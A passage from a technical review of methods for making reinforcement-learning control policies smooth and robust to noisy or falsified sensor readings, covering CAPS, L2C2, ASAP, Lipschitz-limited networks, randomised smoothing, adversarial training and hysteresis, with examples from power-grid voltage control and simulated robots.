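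CAPS (Conditioning for Action Policy Smoothness), a method from 2021, skips the search. As Kwak and Hwang (2026), in *Enhancing Control Policy Smoothness by Aligning Actions with Predictions from Preceding States*, describe it, CAPS draws a random reading from a normal distribution around $s$ and penalises the difference between the two actions. Another term penalises the difference between consecutive actions. L2C2 (locally Lipschitz continuous constraint), from 2022, adapts the neighbourhood to the plant's movement. If $s'$ is the state that follows $s$, it compares the action at $s$ with the action at

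$$\tilde{s} = s + u\,(s' - s) ,$$

where $u$ is random and lies between −1 and 1. When the plant hardly moves, L2C2 smooths only a small region.

Kwak and Hwang's own method, ASAP, trains an extra output of the network to predict the next action from the previous state, without using invented readings. It penalises the squared difference between this prediction and the action the policy then chooses. It also penalises sudden changes in the action's rate of change, using a term from a method called Grad-CAPS. The table shows Kwak and Hwang's results for two simulated robots trained with PPO. Roughness is an average of the frequencies in the command sequence, weighted by their amplitudes, so a jittery policy scores higher.

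| Penalty | Hopper reward | Hopper roughness | Walker reward | Walker roughness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2,902 | 1.71 | 2,654 | 1.76 |
| CAPS | 2,362 | 0.28 | 2,179 | 0.57 |
| L2C2 | 2,345 | 1.34 | 2,014 | 1.69 |
| Grad-CAPS | 2,737 | 0.19 | 1,967 | 0.34 |
| ASAP | 2,691 | 0.18 | 3,128 | 0.35 |

The rewards have standard deviations of about 900 to 1,200, so most of the differences in reward may be due to chance. The reductions in roughness are much clearer. But with Soft Actor-Critic, CAPS and L2C2 hardly reduced roughness on these two robots, while ASAP reduced it by 42% and 30%.

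A policy can have low roughness and still be sensitive to false readings. If the feeder's voltages always rise and fall together, the earlier inverter policy with ten slopes of +3 and ten of −3 has zero roughness, yet an undetected error can move its output by 70% of the inverter's rating. ASAP would not penalise this sensitivity, because it uses only states that the plant produces. Neither would a simplified form of L2C2 that uses the same $u$ for every sensor, because all its test points lie on the line through $s$ and $s'$. Kwak and Hwang regard fidelity to the plant's real behaviour as an advantage, and for jitter it probably is. Against falsified data, the cruder random noise of CAPS covers more of the relevant directions.

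### Averages and worst cases

A penalty averaged over a batch can leave a few very sensitive states almost untouched. Kobayashi and Yamanaka (2026), in *Redesigning Regularization for Effective Policy Smoothing*, identify this as one of three reasons why the original L2C2 has little effect. Another is that L2C2's measure of the difference between two policies levels off at a maximum, so it provides almost no gradient for training where the policies differ greatly.

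The remaining fault in the original L2C2 appears when there are many inputs. It draws a separate $u$ for each input and gives test points close to $s$ up to 100 times as much weight as distant ones, but it measures closeness by the largest $|u|$. The largest of 123 random numbers between 0 and 1 averages 0.992, so with 123 voltages almost every test point counts as distant and gets nearly the minimum weight.

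Their revised method, L2C2-v2, corrects all three faults. It replaces the average of the penalties $\ell_i$ with

$$T \ln \sum_{i} e^{\ell_i / T} ,$$

where $T$ is the batch average. Suppose that 99 states have a penalty of 1 and one has a penalty of 20. In an ordinary average, each state has 1% of the influence on the next adjustment to the network. With this formula $T$ is 1.19, and the sensitive state has more than 99.99% of the influence.

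Kobayashi and Yamanaka tested L2C2-v2 on three simulated tasks with two learning methods, adding noise to the sensor readings. L2C2-v2 made the actions smoother in all six combinations of task and method and improved the reward in five. The original L2C2 brought almost no benefit. Removing any one of the three corrections made the new method markedly worse.

Even this formula covers only the states in the batch and the test points drawn around them. The narrow regions of wrong actions described earlier are so small that training may never draw a point inside one. These penalties can reduce jitter and typical sensitivity, but an engineer needs another method to prove a minimum flip distance.

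### Networks with a built-in limit

A network is a chain of layers, and each layer can enlarge a change in its input by at most a known factor. If no input changes by more than $r$, then no output of a layer with weights $W$ changes by more than $\|W\|_\infty r$, where $\|W\|_\infty$ is the largest sum of absolute weights leading to any one output. Common activation functions such as ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero, do not enlarge changes. The factors therefore multiply, and the whole network has a Lipschitz constant of at most

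$$L = \|W_1\|_\infty \|W_2\|_\infty \cdots \|W_M\|_\infty .$$

For factors of 3, 2 and 4, a change of 0.001 in every reading moves each output by at most 0.024. This bound holds for all readings, including those that never occurred in training.

In an ordinary network, the product is usually too large to be useful. Chung and Zhang's design has four layers with 512 inputs each. If their weights average 0.02 in absolute value, each of those layers has a factor of at least 10.2, and their product is at least about 11,000, before counting the first layer. The bound can also be far above the true constant. If one layer outputs two copies of a reading and the next subtracts one from the other, the factors are 1 and 2, so $L$ is 2 even though the output never changes.

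Wu and colleagues therefore control the product during training. They give each layer an adjustable limit on its factor, rescale the weights to match it, and add a penalty when the product of the limits exceeds a chosen target. The trained network may still exceed the target, but an engineer can calculate the final product exactly and use that as the guarantee.

They trained these networks to imitate expert controllers, then perturbed the readings by up to 0.03, or up to 0.10 for CartPole, the task of balancing a pole on a cart. The table gives average rewards. The worst case is the lowest average among the kinds of perturbation they tried.

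| Task | Target for L | Ordinary network, correct readings | Limited network, correct readings | Ordinary network, worst case | Limited network, worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 50 | 3,340 | 3,330 | 889 | 1,094 |
| Walker | 30 | 4,378 | 4,370 | 1,394 | 2,268 |
| Humanoid | 5 | 5,399 | 5,313 | 2,348 | 3,548 |
| CartPole | 10 | 483 | 473 | 186 | 207 |

The limit reduced the reward with correct readings by at most about 2% and improved every worst case, though results varied widely between runs. For comparison, training on the same data with a penalty on differences between nearby states left the worst cases almost unchanged. A limit that was too tight reduced performance with correct readings, while one that was too loose had little effect.

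The measured improvements were larger than the guarantees alone would suggest. If the Hopper network meets its target of 50, an error of 0.03 can still move each motor command by up to 1.5, on a range from −1 to 1. The humanoid's target of 5 gives a more useful limit: the same error can move a command by at most 0.15, on a range from −0.4 to 0.4. For CartPole, Wu and colleagues prove that the probabilities the network assigns to its two actions change by at most $2L$ times the error. With $L = 10$ and an error of 0.1, this bound is 2, but no change can exceed 1.

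LipsNet, a design from 2023, takes another approach. (Wu and colleagues use the same name for their own network.) According to Kobayashi and Yamanaka, LipsNet computes the gradient of the network's output at the current readings and rescales the output to give the gradient a chosen size. In simplified form, a network $g$ becomes

$$f(x) = K\,\frac{g(x)}{\|\nabla g(x)\|} ,$$

where training adjusts $K$, which can also depend on the readings. This lets the policy be steep where the task needs it, but the gradient calculation adds computing time to every decision.

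The formula does not by itself guarantee a slope of at most $K$ everywhere. Suppose a ReLU network computes $g(x) = x$ below $x = 1$ and $g(x) = 2x - 1$ above it. With $K = 1$, the rescaled output approaches 1 just below $x = 1$ and drops to about 0.5 just above it, so the rescaling has introduced a jump where the original network was continuous. Smooth activation functions would turn the jump into a steep ramp.

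In Kwak and Hwang's tests, LipsNet alone did not clearly outperform an ordinary network. When trained with Soft Actor-Critic, the LipsNet walker had a reward of 3,942 and a roughness of 0.92, while the ordinary network had 4,476 and 0.82. Adding ASAP to LipsNet raised the reward to 4,475 and cut the roughness to 0.49. A later design, LipsNet++, filters the input by frequency and penalises the network's gradient. That penalty should reduce sensitivity at the training states, but it does not limit the gradient elsewhere.

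### Randomised smoothing

Randomised smoothing gives a guarantee without limiting the network's weights. The controller makes many copies of the current readings, adds independent Gaussian noise of standard deviation $v$ to each, runs the policy on all of them and takes the most common action. A narrow region of wrong actions affects few copies, so it rarely changes the action taken.

Yang, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *Certified Robust Control under Adversarial Perturbations*, use this method in vehicle control. If the most common choice has probability $p_a$ and the runner-up has probability $p_b$, no change in the readings of total size below

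$$R = \frac{v}{2}\left(\Phi^{-1}(p_a) - \Phi^{-1}(p_b)\right)$$

can alter the result. This $R$ is the certified radius. With only two actions, $p_b$ is $1 - p_a$ and the radius is $v\,\Phi^{-1}(p_a)$. If 99% of the copies agree, it is $2.33v$.

Ford and colleagues' formula for flips caused by noise is the same expression, with $1 - p_a$ as the flip rate. It gives an upper limit on how far a typical noisy reading is from a flip under the original policy. It also gives a lower limit on how far the controller's current reading is from a flip under the smoothed policy.

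In practice the controller estimates $p_a$ from a finite number of copies, which limits the radius it can certify. If 1,000 copies all agree, $p_a$ is at least 0.993 with 99.9% confidence, which gives a radius of $2.46v$. If all copies still agree, the radius rises to $3.2v$ with 10,000 copies and $3.8v$ with 100,000. A controller that decides once an hour has plenty of time to evaluate that many copies, but one that decides every few milliseconds may not.

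The added noise also removes details that the policy may need. For example, the right action may differ only within a narrow band of voltages. If the band is narrower than $1.35v$, less than half of the copies fall inside it, even when the true reading is at its centre. With two actions, the smoothed policy therefore never chooses the action for that band. To certify a radius of 5.8σ for one sensor with 1,000 copies, $v$ must be at least 2.4σ. With σ = 0.001 p.u., this removes any band narrower than about 0.003 p.u., which is useful if the band was a training error but harmful otherwise.

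For continuous outputs, Yang and colleagues take the median over the noisy copies. Under an error of total size ε, this median stays between the percentiles $\Phi(-\varepsilon/v)$ and $\Phi(\varepsilon/v)$ of the outputs at the true readings. If ε equals $v$, these are the 16th and 84th percentiles.

Taking the median output over noisy copies of the input removes isolated spikes but does not reduce a steady slope. If a controller reads one voltage and its output only rises or only falls as that voltage increases, the median equals the original output. The learned inverter policy with a slope of 60 would therefore keep that slope. Taking the mean would reduce it, because the mean of an output with total range $B$ has a slope of at most $B/(v\sqrt{2\pi})$, where $v$ is the standard deviation of the Gaussian noise. The inverter's range is 0.88, so lowering the slope to the 7.3 of the standard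 Category B curve would require $v = 0.048$ p.u., nearly the distance from nominal voltage to the edge of the permitted band.

Yang and colleagues smooth a network that estimates road friction from a camera image, rather than the controller itself. The smoothing turns the estimate into a certified interval, and a conventional robust controller then steers the vehicle safely for any friction in that interval. A larger assumed perturbation widens the interval and makes the controller more cautious, so much so that the vehicle may stop. On a feeder, a network could estimate unmetered loads in the same way and leave the switching to a controller with known behaviour.

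### Comparing a certified radius with the alarm threshold

A certified radius and an alarm threshold often differ in three ways. The radius may be measured in normalised readings and the threshold in noise units. The radius may also limit the total change across sensors, while the threshold limits the change at each sensor. Finally, the threshold leaves out the prediction error.

Suppose a policy reads 20 voltages, each with noise of σ = 0.001 p.u., and normalises them so that 0 stands for 0.8 p.u. and 1 for 1.2 p.u. If its certified radius is 0.05 in Euclidean norm, the radius in voltage is 0.05 × 0.4 p.u. = 0.020 p.u., or 20σ. When all 20 readings are wrong by the same amount, the certificate covers errors of up to 20σ/√20, or 4.5σ, per sensor. Undetected errors can reach 5.8σ per sensor, so the certificate is too weak to cover them. If only 11 sensors can give false readings and the other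 nine have ordinary noise, the total error is at most about 19.5σ, which is just within the radius.

The controller has no access to the true voltages, but it can calculate the radius at the readings it receives. If the true voltages lie within that distance of the readings, they lead to the same action. The controller can therefore check during operation whether its current decision is safe from undetected errors, and switch to a simpler rule when it is not.

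Randomised smoothing needs much more noise when many sensors can be wrong together. If each of 100 readings can be off by 5.8σ, the total size of the perturbation (its Euclidean norm) is 58σ. With 1,000 copies, the noise level $v$ must then be at least 24σ, or 0.024 p.u., at every sensor. A policy that relies on the feeder's average voltage might tolerate this, because the noise mostly cancels in the average, but one that depends on the voltage at a single distant node probably would not.

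A joint chi-square check helps here because it limits the total size directly. If the check is set to give one false alarm a month, its threshold for 100 sensors corresponds to a total residual of 13.4σ. If the predictions are exact, $v$ need only be 5.4σ. Improving the check therefore reduces the noise that smoothing has to add.

For a network with a limit per sensor, rescaling the readings simplifies the comparison. Before the readings enter the network, the engineer divides each one by that sensor's τ + η, the largest error that can go undetected. No undetected error then exceeds 1, so it can change each output by at most the network's Lipschitz constant. If the outputs are Q values, no undetected error can change the action while the gap between the two highest is more than twice that constant.

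### Adversarial training

Adversarial training exposes a policy to harmful perturbations while it learns. Chung and Zhang trained their voltage controller for 9,000 simulated days. After the first 1,000, the training program replaced the true next state with a perturbed one about half of the time. The network then learned from the target

$$r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s'_{\text{adv}}, a') ,$$

where $s'_{\text{adv}}$ is the perturbed version of the next state. They trained one network on simple perturbations calculated in a single step and another on perturbations refined over 20 steps. The table compares both with the ordinary network over 50 simulated days.

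| Training | Reward, correct readings | Reward, simple perturbations | Reward, refined perturbations | Voltage violations, simple | Voltage violations, refined |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | −7.11 | −23.34 | −19.96 | 3,000 | 5,437 |
| On simple perturbations | −6.88 | −9.43 | −10.35 | 0 | 257 |
| On refined perturbations | −6.73 | −9.16 | −8.49 | 0 | 0 |

Both kinds of adversarial training slightly improved the reward when sensor readings were correct. Chung and Zhang suggest that the perturbations made the network explore more situations. However, they report no spread between training runs, so a 5% improvement could be chance, but the reduction in violations is too large for that.

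These results may depend on how predictable the simulated feeder is. The perturbations could move each voltage reading by the full width of the permitted band, so the readings gave almost no information about where a voltage was within that band. A controller that still kept every voltage within its limits probably relied on other inputs, such as battery charge and previous device settings, or chose settings that suit a wide range of loads. The test used three daily load profiles with random variations of up to 20%, so it could not show whether such a controller would detect an unusual event.

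Adversarial training also provides no guarantee. The network trained on simple perturbations had no violations when tested on them, but 257 when tested on refined perturbations. A stronger search might find violations for the other network as well.

Pan, Lee and colleagues (2021), in *Improving Robustness of Reinforcement Learning for Power System Control with Adversarial Training*, found the same dependence on the adversary's strength. They used a controller that had won a 2020 competition to run a simulated power grid. Their adversaries disconnected power lines. One effective adversary had learned which lines mattered most. On a scale where doing nothing without an adversary scores 0 and ideal operation scores 100, the original controller scored 41.2 without an adversary and −76.5 against that adversary.

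Training against the learned adversary raised these scores to 56.3 and −39.0. Training against random disconnections gave 42.2 and −85.7, so it did not help against the stronger adversary. Both groups of controllers followed the same training procedure, so extra training time alone is unlikely to explain the higher score without an adversary.

This result does not show that the controller became less sensitive to its readings. The lines were disconnected and the sensors reported this correctly, so the right response was often a large change of action. Training on real faults can prepare a controller for emergencies while leaving it just as sensitive to false data.

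### Margins and waiting times for discrete actions

A policy with discrete actions must switch somewhere, and no penalty can remove that boundary. Training can still widen the action gap elsewhere. For Q-networks, Zhang, Chen and colleagues use the penalty

$$\max\left\{ \max_{\|\hat{s}-s\| \le \varepsilon}\; \max_{b \neq a}\, \left[Q(\hat{s},b) - Q(\hat{s},a)\right],\; -c \right\} ,$$

where $a$ is the best action at the correct readings. The penalty reaches its minimum when $a$ leads every alternative by at least $c$ at all nearby readings. Close to a real switching point this is impossible. If a capacitor should be off just above 0.970 p.u. and on just below it, "off" and "on" cannot both lead by $c$ at the same nearby voltages. A strong penalty may then distort the Q values or shift the switching point.

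Hysteresis deals with the boundary directly. The controller keeps its current action $a$ and switches to $b$ only if

$$Q(y,b) - Q(y,a) > m ,$$

where $y$ is the reading and $m$ is a fixed margin. Let $D$ be the most that an undetected error can change this difference in value. If $L_a$ and $L_b$ are the per-sensor Lipschitz constants of the two Q functions, $D$ is at most $(L_a + L_b)(\tau + \eta)$. At the true value $x$, a switch therefore implies

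$$Q(x,b) - Q(x,a) > m - D .$$

If $m$ is at least $D$, the controller can switch only to an action that also has the higher value at the true readings. This guarantee holds even next to a switching point, where an ordinary policy has no margin. It requires accurate learned values and a limit on the slope of the Q functions for all readings, so hysteresis works best with a network that has such a limit.

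In the capacitor example, an undetected error of 0.0058 p.u. changes the difference in value by 0.58. Suppose that switching the capacitor on becomes the better choice below 0.970 p.u. With $m = 0.58$, the controller switches it on only when the reading falls below 0.9642, so the true voltage is certainly below 0.970. If the capacitor raises the voltage by 0.020 p.u., the corresponding point for switching it off is 0.990, and the controller does so only when the reading rises above 0.9958.

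The less sensitive controller acts later, and the delay depends on how fast the voltage falls. If an undetected error also makes the reading 0.0058 too high, the controller does not act until the true voltage falls to 0.9584.

| How the voltage falls | Delay with correct readings | Longest delay with an undetected error |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 p.u. per hour | 35 minutes | 70 minutes |
| 0.002 p.u. per minute | 2.9 minutes | 5.8 minutes |
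| From 0.980 to 0.950 at once | None | None |

Hysteresis delays the response to slow changes but not to large, sudden ones. It also doubles the maximum loss from a single decision under an undetected error, from 0.58 to 1.16, because the margin can make the controller keep a worse action. Hysteresis is therefore most useful where switching itself does damage, as with the capacitor that false readings could operate thousands of times a day. With the margin, the true voltage must cross the switching point before each operation.

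A switching penalty in the reward has a similar effect, because the network learns to switch only when the benefit exceeds the penalty. Chung and Zhang's reward includes one, but under perturbation their adversarially trained controllers still made 6.2 to 8.7 switches per hour across all devices. The margin the network learns is also only as accurate as its Q values, while an engineer can set $m$ exactly.

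A minimum dwell time makes the controller keep each setting for a fixed period, during which no reading can change the action and the flip distance is effectively unlimited. With a dwell time of 15 minutes, a controller that acts every four seconds can operate a capacitor at most 96 times a day instead of 21,600. The dwell time also gives slower checks time to raise an alarm. The cumulative-sum test described earlier needs 13 readings on average to detect a constant bias of 2σ, so it would usually do so within a minute, before a second wrong operation.

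A dwell time does not prevent the wrong operation that starts it, and it keeps the wrong setting in place for 15 minutes. Engineers can add an exception for voltage readings too far outside the permitted band to be explained by an undetected error.

Another option is to accept small changes of action. Yang and colleagues define a set of safe answers for each true condition and certify only that the network's answer stays within it. For example, predicting rain on a sunny day is safe because it only makes the vehicle more cautious. The simple tap-changer rule fails the 5.8σ condition at every voltage, but an undetected error of 0.0058 p.u. is smaller than the rule's step of 0.00625 p.u., so it can move the tap by at most one position. If the feeder tolerates a tap that is one position off, the rule is safe at every voltage.

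### Does smoothing slow down necessary responses?

The main objection to a smoother policy is that it may respond too weakly or too late in an emergency. Some results support this. When Kobayashi and Yamanaka strengthened the penalty on Ant, a simulated four-legged robot rewarded for speed, its actions became smoother and its reward fell. Kwak and Hwang attribute the small loss on Hopper to too much smoothing where the robot has to change its actions quickly.

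A policy with a limit on how strongly it responds to its readings can still change its action quickly when the readings change a lot. The Category B inverter curve has a slope of only 7.3, but if the voltage suddenly drops to 0.92 p.u., the curve still calls for the full 44% of rated power. A penalty on the difference between consecutive actions discourages this jump. Limits on the response to readings are therefore better suited to emergency control than the time-based terms in CAPS, Grad-CAPS and ASAP.

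Smoothing can even improve fast responses. Kobayashi and Yamanaka trained policies in simulation to make a four-legged robot follow velocity commands, then tested them on the real robot. Partway through training, the smoothed policy followed the commands less accurately than the ordinary one, but by the end there was no significant difference, and the robot used less energy with the smoothed policy. They then doubled the sideways speed and removed the pauses between commands. The robot fell over with the ordinary policy but kept its balance with the smoothed one. This last test was a video demonstration without reported success rates, so it is weaker evidence than the measurements.

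None of these experiments tested a smoothed policy in a grid emergency such as the load-shedding task described earlier. The robots also differ from a feeder because jittery commands alone can make them fall. Rewards measured with correct sensor readings offer some reassurance, but an average over ordinary operation may include few moments when a fast response matters. An operator would have to test those moments separately.

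If one limit for all inputs is too restrictive, engineers can set limits for particular sensors or responses. On a humanoid robot, He and Nakamura found that a single limit of 2.0 on the policy was already close to the point where control became unstable, yet the robot was still too stiff when pushed. Yielding to a push requires the policy to respond to the displaced joints, and a tight overall limit suppresses that response. They instead limited the combined stiffness of the policy and the motor controllers in each direction, and only with respect to joint positions. On a real robot, the hand settled 1.2 seconds after an impact instead of 2.4. They used a soft penalty, so the method provides no guarantee.

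For falsified readings, the natural choice is to limit the sensors that an adversary could reach. If $L_i$ is the policy's largest slope for sensor $i$, an undetected error can move the output by at most

$$\sum_i L_i\,(\tau_i + \eta_i) ,$$

where the sum covers the sensors that may give false readings. Take the inverter policy with a slope of +3 for each of 20 voltages, on a feeder where that response is stable. Suppose that 15 of the sensors have secure channels. Limiting the other five to a combined slope of 7.3 reduces the largest undetected change from 0.17 to 0.085 of the inverter's rating. If all 20 voltages really fall by 0.01 p.u., the policy still responds with 0.52 instead of 0.60. Applying the limit of 7.3 to all 20 sensors together would cut that response to 0.07.

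Limits can also vary with the voltage. Errors in the inverter's sensor readings can reach 0.0116 p.u. without being detected, so a true voltage of at least 0.95 p.u., the bottom of the permitted band, cannot read below 0.938 p.u. unless the error is detected. A policy could therefore respond gently to readings above 0.938 p.u. and steeply to lower ones, and no undetected error could trigger the steep response while the true voltage was within the band. A real fall to 0.92 p.u. would still get a strong response, but a real fall to 0.94 p.u. would get only a gentle one.
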